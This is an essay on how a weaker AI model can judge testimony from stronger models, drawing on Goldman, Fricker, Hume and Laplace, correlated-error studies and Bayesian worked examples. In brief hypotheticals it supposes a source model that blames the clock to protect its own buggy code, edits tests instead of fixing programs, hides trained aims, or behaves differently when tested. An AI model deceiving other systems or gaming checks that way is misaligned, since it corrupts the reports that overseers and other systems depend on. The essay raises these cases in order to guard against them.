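Everyone in this debate agrees that defeaters can cancel trust, and most would agree that a hearer has to be able to respond to them. Lackey imagines Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn's belief is true and comes from someone who knows, but Quinn doesn't know that Kevin is moving, because he would have believed Kevin even with massive evidence that Kevin was lying. For the same reason, a weaker system that always defers to a stronger one doesn't gain knowledge from what it is told, even when it is true.

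It is harder to say how actively the receiver should look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy. Fricker argues that if a hearer must stay alert for them, she is already assessing the speaker, and little remains of the right to trust without assessment. But if she doesn't have to look, default trust lets her believe whatever she notices no problem with. A weaker model will notice fewer problems, so it would be allowed to believe more, which is a good reason not to let it rely on default trust alone.

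Hume gave a list of grounds for suspecting a witness. Witnesses may contradict each other, be few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or with too much vehemence. The last of these is a poor guide to models. On the other hand, a model can check some things that an eighteenth-century juror could not. Take again the source that blames the server's clock for a failing test:

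- The receiver asks the server for the time and finds that it is correct. This counts against the claim, though the tool could also be at fault. Fricker would weigh the tool's result against the trust that the source had earned before it spoke, and not lower that trust merely because the claim was surprising. Otherwise the surprise counts twice, and a receiver would resist a stronger source exactly when it had something new to learn. Hume's example of an Indian prince shows the risk. The prince had never seen water freeze and refused to believe the first reports of frost, which Hume thought good reasoning, though the reports were true.
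- The source never looked. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You open your eyes and discover that he is blindfolded. A source that describes the contents of a log file is in his position if the record of its tool calls shows that it never opened the file.
- Training rewarded the source for agreeing. Suppose it endorses 95% of the receiver's correct guesses and 60% of the wrong ones. Its endorsement then means little, but an objection means a good deal, since it objects to 40% of wrong guesses and only 5% of right ones. The receiver could also ask its question without revealing its guess.
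- Nobody has tested the source on questions like this one. The figure of 93% came from software faults, and this may be a broken network card. A weak receiver might not notice, because telling the two apart can take the very knowledge it lacks. The developer should therefore describe the tested range in terms the receiver can apply, such as programming languages or file types.
- The message carries no proof of where it came from. The good record belongs to a particular model, which may not be the sender. A statement in the message that its author is highly reliable doesn't help. Even Reid, for all his confidence in testimony, remarked that no one of common sense takes a man's own word for his honesty.

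These don't all call for the same response. The correct clock is evidence that the claim is false. A missing signature or an untested kind of question only removes a reason to believe it, so the receiver should return to what it would have thought without the message rather than conclude the opposite.

### First contact

Once a receiver can recognise defeaters like these, the two camps agree about most cases. If a source has a good record, reductionists say the record justifies trust, and anti-reductionists can say it strengthens an entitlement the receiver already had. If something is visibly wrong, both say the receiver should withhold belief. They still disagree about a source that has no record and shows no sign of trouble. For example, a supplier's new model might tell a small purchasing model, in their first exchange, that the part it wants went out of production in March.

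The tourist and notebook cases support different answers, and the difference seems to be background knowledge. We know roughly why people in the street answer questions, that locals tend to know where hotels are, and that few of them gain anything by misdirecting visitors. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the philosopher Tim Kenyon defends local reductionism by appealing to this kind of context. We know nothing about the aliens in the notebook case, not even that their marks mean what they would mean in English. If background knowledge does explain the difference, the tourist case doesn't support default trust, because the tourist has evidence about people in general.

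The supplier's model falls in between. It almost certainly means by its words what anyone else would, and it is probably competent at whatever its maker's earlier models did well. But the receiver has little background knowledge about whether it is sincere. In the game with the death room, some models deceived the others every time and one hardly ever did, so the receiver can infer very little from knowing only that the speaker is a language model. The supplier may also have a more expensive replacement to sell, and Hume thought that kind of interest should make us suspicious.

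The receiver's general knowledge of such messages can also settle the matter. If it knows that a significant share of first messages from unknown models are false, Fricker's rule applies: when a significant percentage of things of one kind lack some feature, you shouldn't infer that a thing has the feature merely because it is of that kind. An anti-reductionist can accept the same fact as a defeater. If the receiver knows that nearly all such messages are true, the reductionist has the evidence she wanted. The two sides still disagree about what the receiver may believe when it has no idea how often such messages are true.

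Reid feared that a hearer who always demanded reasons could never learn anything. This is less of a worry for a model that can treat a claim as a hypothesis without believing it. The purchasing model can look the part up in another catalogue, place an order it can cancel, and record whether the message was right. After a few dozen messages, the source has a track record. But some claims can't be checked before a decision is due, so the receiver needs a starting level of trust, which in practice its developer chooses.

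Goldman observes that default trust doesn't help when two sources contradict each other. If a second unknown model says that the part is still in production, the receiver might be entitled to believe either message on its own, but it can't believe both. To choose between them, it has to find out something about the sources.

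## How can it judge a source that knows more than it does?

The purchasing model asked about the part because it couldn't answer the question itself, so when two stronger models disagree, it can't choose between them by working out the right answer. Goldman calls this the *novice-expert problem*, the problem of how someone who can't assess a claim can tell which supposed expert to believe. Plato raised it in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

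Experts can judge each other more easily because they can compare a colleague's answers with their own, but the same comparison will mislead a weaker model judging a stronger one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked them wrong wherever they were right and it was wrong. A receiver that grades this way can never discover that a source is more accurate than itself, because its own answers always get a perfect score.

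Goldman therefore looks for evidence about the experts rather than about the question, and lists five kinds:

- the arguments they give for their own views and against their rivals';
- whether other experts agree with them;
- how third parties rate their expertise, including through formal credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

### Arguments

A novice can check some of the statements in an expert's argument. Goldman calls these *exoteric*. He calls a statement *esoteric* if it belongs to the expert's field and the novice can't tell whether it is true. If a large coding model attributes a failing test to the server's clock, its statement "the timestamps run two hours ahead" is exoteric for a small model that can print the timestamps. "The scheduler drops jobs dated in the future" may be esoteric, and so may the inference from either statement to why the test fails.

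In *direct argumentative justification*, the hearer has good reason to believe an argument's premises and to think they strongly support its conclusion. This requires following the argument, so novices rarely get it from experts. In *indirect argumentative justification*, the hearer infers from how a speaker argues that the speaker probably has more expertise, and so is probably right. Goldman imagines a dispute in which one expert rebuts all the other's evidence, while the other never rebuts anything. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but can see that only one expert offers them, which Goldman takes as some evidence of expertise. He is more wary of quick and smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give them too, and he cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanor is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it.

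Training creates a similar market for language models, because it rewards whatever the raters find convincing. A capable model can also produce a rebuttal to almost anything on request. If a source hasn't answered an objection, it may just not have been asked to, though a formal debate would at least let both sides reply.

### Impossible statistics

A receiver should still be able to discount an argument whose own numbers can't be right. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this in over a million trials with six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. Each model read a workplace message thread in which four sources (a senior figure, an outside institution, a third-party reference and an analyst) disagreed about a number, and then gave its own estimate. The number was a company's customer retention, the return on an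 advertising campaign, or the prevalence of a disease.

The researchers varied how the analyst supported the figure. Some messages stated it without support. Others described a plausible method and gave either no statistics, valid statistics or impossible ones. In the retention case, the impossible version reported a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, but an interval that narrow would have required a sample in the millions. In the advertising case, it reported a *p*-value about ten times smaller than the test could produce. The last group of messages used jargon from the wrong field.

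When asked to review the analyst's claim on its own, the models named the exact flaw in the retention case at least 95% of the time. In the disease case, five of the six did so at least 75% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 20% of the time. Almost none caught the advertising flaw. The models also criticized every valid claim, so only naming the specific flaw shows that they could detect it.

To measure the analyst's influence in the thread, Pradhan and Goley computed

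influence = (*e* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*),

where *e* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the other sources. It is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. When the analyst was the only dissenter, describing a plausible method already moved the models most of the way towards the analyst. Adding valid statistics moved them further, and impossible statistics had about 74% of that extra pull. They should have had none.

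When asked only which source was most credible, the models chose the analyst 76 to 100% of the time when the analyst gave impossible statistics, and 7 to 36% of the time when the analyst made a bare claim, so they weren't just drifting towards a precise number. In the retention case, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the interval in 12 to 29% of trials, but still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three quarters of those. Sonnet called the interval "suspicious" and still decided to give the analysis significant weight.

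Pradhan and Goley then tried three prompts. Telling the models to evaluate all sources critically changed little. Telling them to verify the statistics usually reduced the influence of both impossible and valid statistics. The last prompt listed the exact faults to look for, which nobody could do without knowing them in advance. It made some models more suspicious of both kinds of statistics and others more trusting of both. The researchers call the result blanket skepticism. Their figures for Opus are a little more encouraging, because it discounted impossible statistics more than valid ones. With the checklist, the analyst's influence on Opus fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible, and by about a quarter, from 0.68 to 0.50, when they were valid.

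Tests on Qwen and OLMo are consistent with this. A simple classifier could detect from the model's internal activity whether a claim's statistics were valid when the claim stood alone, but it did no better than chance at this when the same claim appeared among four sources. It could still distinguish a suitable method from an unsuitable one.

This undermines indirect argumentative justification, which works only if the way a source argues is a sign of expertise. The models ignored jargon from the wrong field, but they gave more weight to arguments that sounded like competent analysis, and a strong source can sound that way whether or not it is right. The experiment used one arrangement of sources, and newer models may do better. Until someone shows that they do, a receiver should give a source little extra credit for an argument it hasn't checked. It would do better to extract the sample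 size and the interval from the conversation and run the calculation separately, which turns part of the argument into direct justification.

### Agreement

If a third model also reports that the part is out of production, should the purchasing model believe it more? Goldman's answer depends on why the third model agrees. Let *H* be the claim, and let *X* and *Y* be two sources that both assert it. The evidence from both together is the likelihood ratio

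P(*X* and *Y* assert *H* | *H* true) / P(*X* and *Y* assert *H* | *H* false).

This equals the ratio for *X* alone multiplied by

P(*Y* asserts *H* | *X* asserts *H*, *H* true) / P(*Y* asserts *H* | *X* asserts *H*, *H* false).

If *Y* would agree with *X* equally often whether the claim is true or false, the second ratio is 1 and *Y* adds nothing. Goldman calls such a source a *non-discriminating reflector*. A guru's devoted follower is one, even if the guru, and therefore the follower, is highly reliable. So is someone who repeats only 40% of what the guru says, if the truth of a claim doesn't affect whether they repeat it. To add something, *Y* must be able to avoid *X*'s mistakes. It could do this by reaching its view separately, as a second eyewitness does, or by checking *X*'s reasons for faults that *X* missed.

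The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a hearer who knows nothing about how two experts are connected may assume they are independent. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field so often share influences. His reply applies even more strongly to language models. Two models that have never exchanged a message may still repeat the same error because both learned it from the same web pages.

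Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Raw agreement is no use for this, since two accurate models mostly agree because both are right. Their measure instead takes the agreement beyond what two independent models of the same accuracy would show, as a share of the most there could be:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

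Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Other studies show the same dependence. On one leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched 33% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. A majority vote of the fifteen models in that study was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote fell short although, for 98.4% of questions, at least one of the fifteen models answered correctly.

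Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well more recent models judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right about 92% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Small open-weight models were right only about 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the frontier models.

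These averages make it possible to estimate Goldman's second ratio, assuming that judges err equally often in both directions. Suppose one frontier judge, right 92% of the time, has already given its verdict:

| Second judge | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Equally accurate and independent | 92% | 8% | 11.5 |
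| Another frontier model | 96% | 60% | 1.6 |
| A small open-weight model | 67% | 45% | 1.5 |

On this estimate, agreement from another frontier model is much weaker evidence than that model's accuracy suggests. It is hardly better than agreement from a much weaker model, because the weaker model's mistakes, though frequent, differ from the source's. For the same reason, the receiver's own guess could be a useful second opinion, unless the source helped train the receiver.

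Choosing models from different companies doesn't reliably solve the problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Less correlation reduces only the second term. The researchers trained classifiers to judge whether a claim was true from the internal activity of 15 models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the classifiers' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

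Agreement between models is still some evidence that they are right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge the logical relationship between sentences. The majority verdict was right 72% of the time overall, but when all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong, and Kohli found that the nine models together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

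A receiver can see how many sources agree, but not why. Five sources may be the same model, presented by one operator under five names. Asking one source the same question ten times doesn't produce ten independent answers either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) points out that a model can give the same answer repeatedly because it has memorized a shortcut or favors an answer's position in the list.

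Gorbett and colleagues offer a test that a receiver could run without knowing any answers. The receiver asks each source two separate questions, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. Two sources that answer yes to both must share an error. After correcting for models' general tendency to say yes, the researchers detected 30 to 78% of shared errors this way, depending on the dataset. The test can't catch a misconception that sources share and apply consistently, because they answer no to the true statement and yes to the false one.

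### Ratings by third parties

Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement, because an authority certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts it considers basic. The equivalents for an AI source are test scores, evaluators' reports and grades from other models. A receiver can read these if it is given them, but a source can invent them, and its maker can publish only the flattering ones.

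Shared errors also affect the grades that models give each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-form answers of 39 others without an answer key. Even after allowing for accuracy, judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, though Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports a related pattern across 18 models, in which judges whose errors depended more on another model's were more likely to approve answers they shouldn't have.

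Checking a judge's accuracy can lead to what *Pramana* (2026), which proposes a system for verifying claims among AI agents, describes as a "measurement regress". The check requires true answers. Where there are none, it requires a stronger judge, whose accuracy someone must then check too. A judge's rating of a source is therefore only as reliable as the evidence it ultimately rests on. If the judge compared the source's answers with known facts, the receiver is relying on a track record, but if the judge only found the answers convincing, the rating is another opinion, and possibly not an independent one.

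### Interests

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that research sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for research sponsored by drug companies. A novice can often find out who paid for a study without understanding oncology, so sponsorship is among the easiest kinds of evidence to get.

A weaker model can learn some of the same things about an AI source, such as who runs it and what they sell. It can also use the source's interests to decide which claims to doubt. The supplier profits if the receiver believes the cheap part is out of production but gains nothing by reporting that it is still available, so the receiver can more readily believe a report that the part is available.

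But a source may also have acquired aims in training that its operator doesn't know about and never wanted. Nobody can disclose these, and the source's denial would be weak evidence. The asker might reveal them by varying what it seems to want, but that takes more than one consultation.

Goldman observes that biases shared by a whole field are even harder to notice, because agreement among colleagues then looks like confirmation. If every developer rewards answers that users like, comparing models from different developers won't reveal errors that users like.

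### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, but a novice who can't tell which answers in a field are right seems unable to know how often an expert has been right. He answers that whether a statement is esoteric, or beyond a novice's ability to check, depends on the novice's position. In 2000, an ordinary person couldn't know whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to see. A novice who finds that someone's predictions keep coming true can infer that this person has some special knowledge, without acquiring it herself. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of thousands.

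AI systems are well suited to judging a source by checking its results. A small model that can't find a bug can still run the program after a larger model has changed it. It can record a forecast and check it once the date has passed. It can use a proof-checking program to confirm a theorem it could never have proved. It can also keep a complete log of the results, while people tend to remember the striking successes.

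A source could still make its record look better than it deserves by editing the test instead of fixing the program, or by forecasting only easy questions. Its operator could also replace it with a cheaper model under the same name. A receiver can guard against some of this if someone other than the source holds the test and chooses the questions, and if the log records the exact model version.

Track records may also not show a receiver which of several sources is more reliable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models tended to miss the same questions in the same direction, so a receiver could watch them for a long time before learning which to believe when they disagree.

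An honest source may also do worse on questions that the receiver can't check. A program that passes its test may still be insecure, and accuracy on forecasts for next week is little evidence of accuracy on forecasts for the next decade. Models are easiest to train on tasks that a computer can grade, so a model may be unusually good at the tasks where it can easily build a track record.

A change in question format can make a source's track record misleading. When Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, asked a set of graduate-level science questions in free-response form instead of multiple choice, failures common to every model reappeared on 12.7% of the questions. A receiver relying on the multiple-choice record would have been overconfident, even though the subject and the questions were the same.

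### Does it take an expert to choose an expert?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that using Goldman's criteria well takes the expertise that novices lack. A climate scientist and a skilled lobbyist can both produce smooth rebuttals. When most scientists agree, dissenters call it groupthink. To judge whether the dissenters are right, a novice would have to know how much scientists in that field should rely on each other, since they do so constantly even in healthy science. A novice who turns to people who rate experts must then decide which raters to trust. Each side accuses the other of financial motives. Track records are disputed too, and even specialists still disagree about how many lives the COVID lockdowns saved or cost. If a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the new ones work well, you still can't tell whether the old ones needed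 replacing.

Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when experts pass judgment on questions outside their field. Levy argues that a novice who picks a winner between two experts does much the same thing with even less knowledge, and that the novice's judgment is at least as unreliable. He accepts that people can gain knowledge by using Goldman's criteria, but says they use them to extend trust they already have. People who trust an institution, whether a major university or a rival to one, will trust the experts it hires, so checking credentials more carefully won't help someone who starts by trusting the wrong institutions.

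Levy would give up on advising novices and instead improve the setting in which they decide whom to trust. When trade expanded and buyers no longer knew sellers personally, governments and trade associations developed other ways of assuring quality. He wants similar arrangements for information, so that the outward signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability more closely.

Much of the evidence from AI supports his objection. The models that accepted an impossible confidence interval were judging an argument by how it was presented, as Levy expects novices to do. Hossain and colleagues needed the correct answers to measure the 0.56 correlation between two models' errors, so a receiver with only the models' answers could not discover it.

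But a developer can obtain those correct answers, which puts an AI receiver in a better position than Levy's novice. The developer can give two sources the same thousand questions and count how often both are wrong, so it doesn't have to guess whether they are independent. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. The developer can also test the receiver by presenting pairs of sources that disagree, showing or hiding a cue such as the sources' past accuracy, and checking whether the cue helps the receiver choose correctly. Levy doubts that the criteria add much for novices who don't already trust well, but a developer can find out whether they help a particular receiver with a particular kind of question.

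The receiver still has to trust the developer's figures, so Levy is right that, from the receiver's point of view, this is still trust. That seems acceptable if the figures rest on something firmer. A developer's report that a source diagnosed 930 of 1,000 known faults rests on the fact that the servers worked again after someone applied the fix. But the developer may also be a novice at judging whether a new drug will be safe in twenty years, or whether a much stronger model's plan has a hidden flaw, and then the measurement regress returns.

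So developers' measurements answer Levy's objection for questions whose answers somebody can eventually check, and for new questions that closely resemble those. For anything else, the receiver is guessing that the source's ability and sincerity carry over, and it should be less confident than the source's record suggests.

Levy's proposal may be easier to carry out for AI systems than for societies, because a developer controls most of its model's input. The developer can attach to each message the sender's verified identity, its measured accuracy on that type of question, and how often the sender and the other sources in the conversation are wrong on the same questions. In the purchasing example, this information would show whether a third report that the part is out of production came from a separate source or from the same model under another name.

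## How far should its belief move?

Suppose the developer has done this measuring, and a message arrives with a note that its sender is right 90% of the time on questions of this kind. The receiver usually shouldn't adopt 90% as its confidence in the claim, because it had its own view beforehand and because the figure doesn't describe how the sender behaves in the other 10% of cases.

### Updating on a message

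Suppose the small coding model whose test keeps failing can identify four possible causes. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to a bug in the latest code change, 0.2 to the server's clock, 0.1 to an outdated library and 0.1 to a full disk. The stronger model identifies the clock as the cause.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, asks how likely this message was under each cause. The chance that the clock is at fault and the source blames it equals 0.2 times the chance that the source blames the clock when the clock is at fault. Each rival has a similar product. Once the message has arrived, only these products matter, so for the source's answer *v* and any rival *y*,

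P(*v* | message) / P(*y* | message) = [P(*v*) / P(*y*)] × [P(source says *v* | *v* true) / P(source says *v* | *y* true)].

When a source says *v*, the receiver multiplies its old odds between two answers by a factor that depends only on the source. If the source would say *v* equally often whichever of the two answers were correct, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* calls such a source a randomizer.

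This first calculation assumes that the source's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong answers. The source then blames the clock 90% of the time when the clock is at fault and 3.3% of the time when something else is, so the factor is 27. The product is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the clock and 0.8 × 0.033 = 0.027 for the other causes combined. The weaker system's belief that the clock is at fault therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.027), or about 0.87.

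If a source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, one reliability number is enough. For a source with reliability *r* and a question with *n* possible answers, the receiver should multiply the odds of the source's answer against any rival by *r*(*n* − 1) / (1 − *r*). This factor depends on the number of possible answers as well as on reliability. If a source is right 40% of the time, the factor is 2 on a question with four answers, so the receiver should become more confident in the source's answer. On a yes-or-no question the factor is 0.67, so the receiver should become less confident in it.

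### Errors that follow a pattern

Mistakes usually have causes, so they tend to cluster. A bug in how a program handles dates can look just like a wrong clock. Suppose that when the latest change has introduced such a bug and the source misdiagnoses it, the source blames the clock 90% of the time. The chance that it blames the clock when the bug is the real cause is then 9%, up from 3.3%. The source is still right 90% of the time, but the factor favoring the clock over the bug has fallen from 27 to 10, and the belief that the clock is at fault rises only to about 0.75.

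The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a more extreme case in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. Somebody draws one number from an urn of a thousand, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that it was 79. If the witness is equally likely to name any of the false numbers when lying, the probability that 79 was drawn is 9/10. Suppose instead that the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness announces that the ball drawn was white. The prior probability is again 1/1000, but the probability that the ball was white is only 9/1008, less than 1%. The results differ because a witness lying about the number has 999 false ones to choose from and will seldom say 79, while a witness lying about a black ball can only say "white."

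A detailed answer can be much stronger evidence than a "yes" from the same source, as long as the source's errors would have been spread across many different answers. The receiver needs to know how often the source makes this particular mistake before applying a reliability figure. The developer can measure this in the same test that gave the 90% figure by recording which wrong answers the source gave, as well as how many.

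### A doubt about sincerity

Suppose errors are evenly spread again, but the source wrote the latest change itself. The receiver thinks there is a 20% chance that the source would blame the clock regardless of the truth, perhaps because its training penalized it for bugs in its own code. The source would then blame the clock with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 if the clock is at fault, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.033 = 0.227 if it isn't. The factor drops to about 4, and the receiver's belief that the clock is at fault rises to only about 0.50.

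| How the source goes wrong | Blames the clock when the clock is at fault | Blames it when the bug is at fault | Blames it when the library or disk is at fault | Belief in the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 90% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.87 |
| Often mistakes the bug for the clock | 90% | 9% | 3.3% | 0.75 |
| Even errors, but a 20% chance of blaming the clock regardless | 92% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 0.50 |
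| Both problems | 92% | 27.2% | 22.7% | 0.47 |

The receiver's belief that the clock is to blame should rise only to 0.50, even though it considered the source very able and probably honest, because the message is also evidence about the source's honesty. Given what the receiver believed, an honest source had only about a 21% chance of blaming the clock, while one protecting its own code was certain to. The message therefore raises the chance that the source is protecting itself from 20% to 55%. If it is, the message contains no information about the cause, and belief in the clock should stay at 0.2. If it isn't, belief should be 0.87. Weighting these two values by their probabilities gives 0.50.

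A modest doubt about sincerity can thus weaken testimony more than a sizeable change in the pattern of honest errors. The clustered mistakes nearly tripled the chance of a false report when the bug was at fault, and a doubt of between 4 and 5% would have had the same effect. Greater ability cannot make up for the doubt. Even if the source never made an honest mistake, the 20% doubt would still cap the factor at 5 and the belief at 0.56. A developer who replaces a strong source model with a still stronger one therefore improves the 90% but may leave the 20% unchanged.

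How much the suspicion lowers belief depends on which answer the source might want to push. If the receiver suspected it of wanting to blame the disk instead, a report blaming the clock would be as good as one from an honest source, and belief would again be 0.87. If the source merely answered at random a fifth of the time, belief would be 0.72. Averaging the doubt into a single reliability figure loses this information. On this question, the source with a 20% chance of blaming the clock regardless of the cause has a 76% chance of being right, but putting 76% into the formula for evenly spread errors gives a belief of 0.70 instead of the correct 0.50.

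Laplace found the same thing with his urn. If the witness has bet on number 79, and so would name it in one lie out of nine, the probability that 79 was drawn falls from 9/10 to 9/120. The bet also makes the witness more likely to report 79 when it is drawn, but allowing for this raises the probability to at most 10/121.

The 20% is the weak point in this calculation. A test can show how often a source is wrong, but there may be no comparable count of how often it would mislead on purpose, especially if it behaves differently when tested. Researchers also don't fully agree on how to represent a partly reliable source mathematically. *Formal models of source reliability* compares the best-known Bayesian models and finds that they differ subtly in their assumptions and behaviour and arguably leave important normative questions open. A receiver could at least try several values for the doubt,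 because the exact figure doesn't matter if its decision is the same at 5% and at 30%.

### The independence assumption

The calculation assumes that, given the true cause, the source's answer is independent of whatever led the receiver to its own probabilities. This is often false when the two models were trained on the same text. Suppose the source had named the bug as the cause, to which the receiver already gave a probability of 0.6. If the assumption holds, that probability should rise to 0.98. But if the source makes the same mistake 30% of the time on questions where the receiver favours a wrong answer, it should rise only to 0.82.

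A receiver can multiply in the factors of several sources only if those sources are also independent of each other. Messages passed along a chain need different treatment, because each link weakens the testimony. Laplace showed that belief eventually returns to what it would have been without any testimony. If there are four possible answers and three models in a row each pass on the right one 90% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other three, the last model is right 74% of the time. Belief in the clock would then be 0.68 instead of 0.87.

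### How models combine a claim with their own view

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, compared language models' updates against this benchmark. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The problems came from eight domains, including arithmetic, word problems, logic, physics and genetics. For each problem, they first measured the probability the model assigned to various answers on its own. They then proposed an answer, either in a user's sentence or as the output of a tool such as a calculator, and measured the probabilities again. In one example, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15 and the calculator reports 137 instead of 127.

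They describe the results with a law. If *q*(*y*) is the probability the model first gave to an answer *y*, its new probability is proportional to

*q*(*y*)^*w* · exp(*φ*(*y*)).

The exponent *w*, the *prior weight*, sets how much the model's earlier view still counts. The *evidence tilt*, *φ*, is the push towards the proposed answer, and is zero for every other answer. For a rational receiver, *w* is 1. If the source's errors are spread evenly, *φ* is the logarithm of the factor computed above, or about 3.3 for a factor of 27. Kawada and Kellis point out that a single number can describe how far to trust a source only when its errors are spread evenly.

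In arithmetic tests on nine of the models, the prior weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. A weight below 1 means that the model gives its earlier confidence less weight when somebody proposes an answer. With a weight of 0.4, the coding model's three-to-one odds in favor of the bug over the clock would shrink to about 1.6 to one before it took the source's word into account.

In the four-cause example this does little harm, because the receiver wasn't very sure of anything. Its belief in the clock would be 0.90 instead of 0.87. The harm is greatest when the receiver has good reason to be confident. Suppose it is 99% sure of one of two answers, and a source whose testimony multiplies the odds by 27 gives the other. By Bayes' rule, the receiver should assign the source's answer a probability of 21%. With a prior weight of 0.4, it would assign 81%.

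The weight models gave their earlier view also depended on the source of the proposed answer, ranging from 0.30 to 0.85 when it came from a user and from 0.00 to 0.44 when it came from a tool. At the extreme, Gemma-4-E4B kept 0.60 of its earlier view after a user's message and none after a tool's output. A small model that consults a larger one through a tool call might therefore discard more of what it knows than if the same words came in conversation. Kawada and Kellis didn't test that directly, since none of their messages came from a source labelled as a stronger model.

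Models were especially likely to accept mistakes they were already inclined to make. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time when somebody proposed it, and comparable wrong answers 6% of the time. So among equally reliable sources, the most dangerous is one whose mistakes match the receiver's. The order of messages also affected what models believed, though it wouldn't affect a rational receiver with independent sources. Each message made the model discount its existing beliefs, including what it had learned from the previous message, so later messages counted for more.

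The low prior weight may not be general. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families, which reasoned before answering multiple-choice questions. A hint that a professor, a friend or the user's dog favoured some answer raised the odds of that answer by roughly the same factor whether the model had found it likely or unlikely, which corresponds to a prior weight of 0.9 to 1.1. The difference might come from the reasoning, the type of question or the measurement method, since Kawada and Kellis mostly read probabilities directly at the answer position.

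But the models in the second study badly misjudged how strong the evidence was. Guo and colleagues told Qwen and Gemma that an independent predictor was right with a stated probability and otherwise was equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options, as in the even-error case above. As the stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the factor should grow 361-fold. It grew about 4.3-fold in Qwen and 1.5-fold in Gemma. When the prompt said the predictor was never right, the models' probability of picking its choice should have dropped to zero, but it rose from 49% to 79% in Qwen and from 49% to 73% in Gemma. The models did move away from an answer when the prompt said it was not the answer, so they could use explicit negative evidence.

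These models have only about two billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. But a developer is likely to have a small model as the receiver, and attaching an accuracy figure to a message evidently doesn't ensure that the receiver gives the message the right weight.

Beliefs with the same probability can differ in how easily later evidence should shift them, so getting the probability right isn't quite enough either. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested this by telling models how often an outcome occurs and then showing them new outcomes. When the question was asked one way, no evidence moved the belief, but when it was asked another way, with the same correct answer, the models gave the rate they had been told as much weight as 54 observations.

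A belief based on testimony should be much easier to shift when the source is in doubt. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) calculates that for an ideal reasoner, one description of a task was worth about 35 worked examples, but fewer than six when it came with a warning that it was only 50% reliable. An ideal reasoner would also use the examples to work out whether this description was accurate or not. GPT-6 Sol instead came close to averaging the two possibilities with fixed weights.

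### The same advice can help one receiver and harm another

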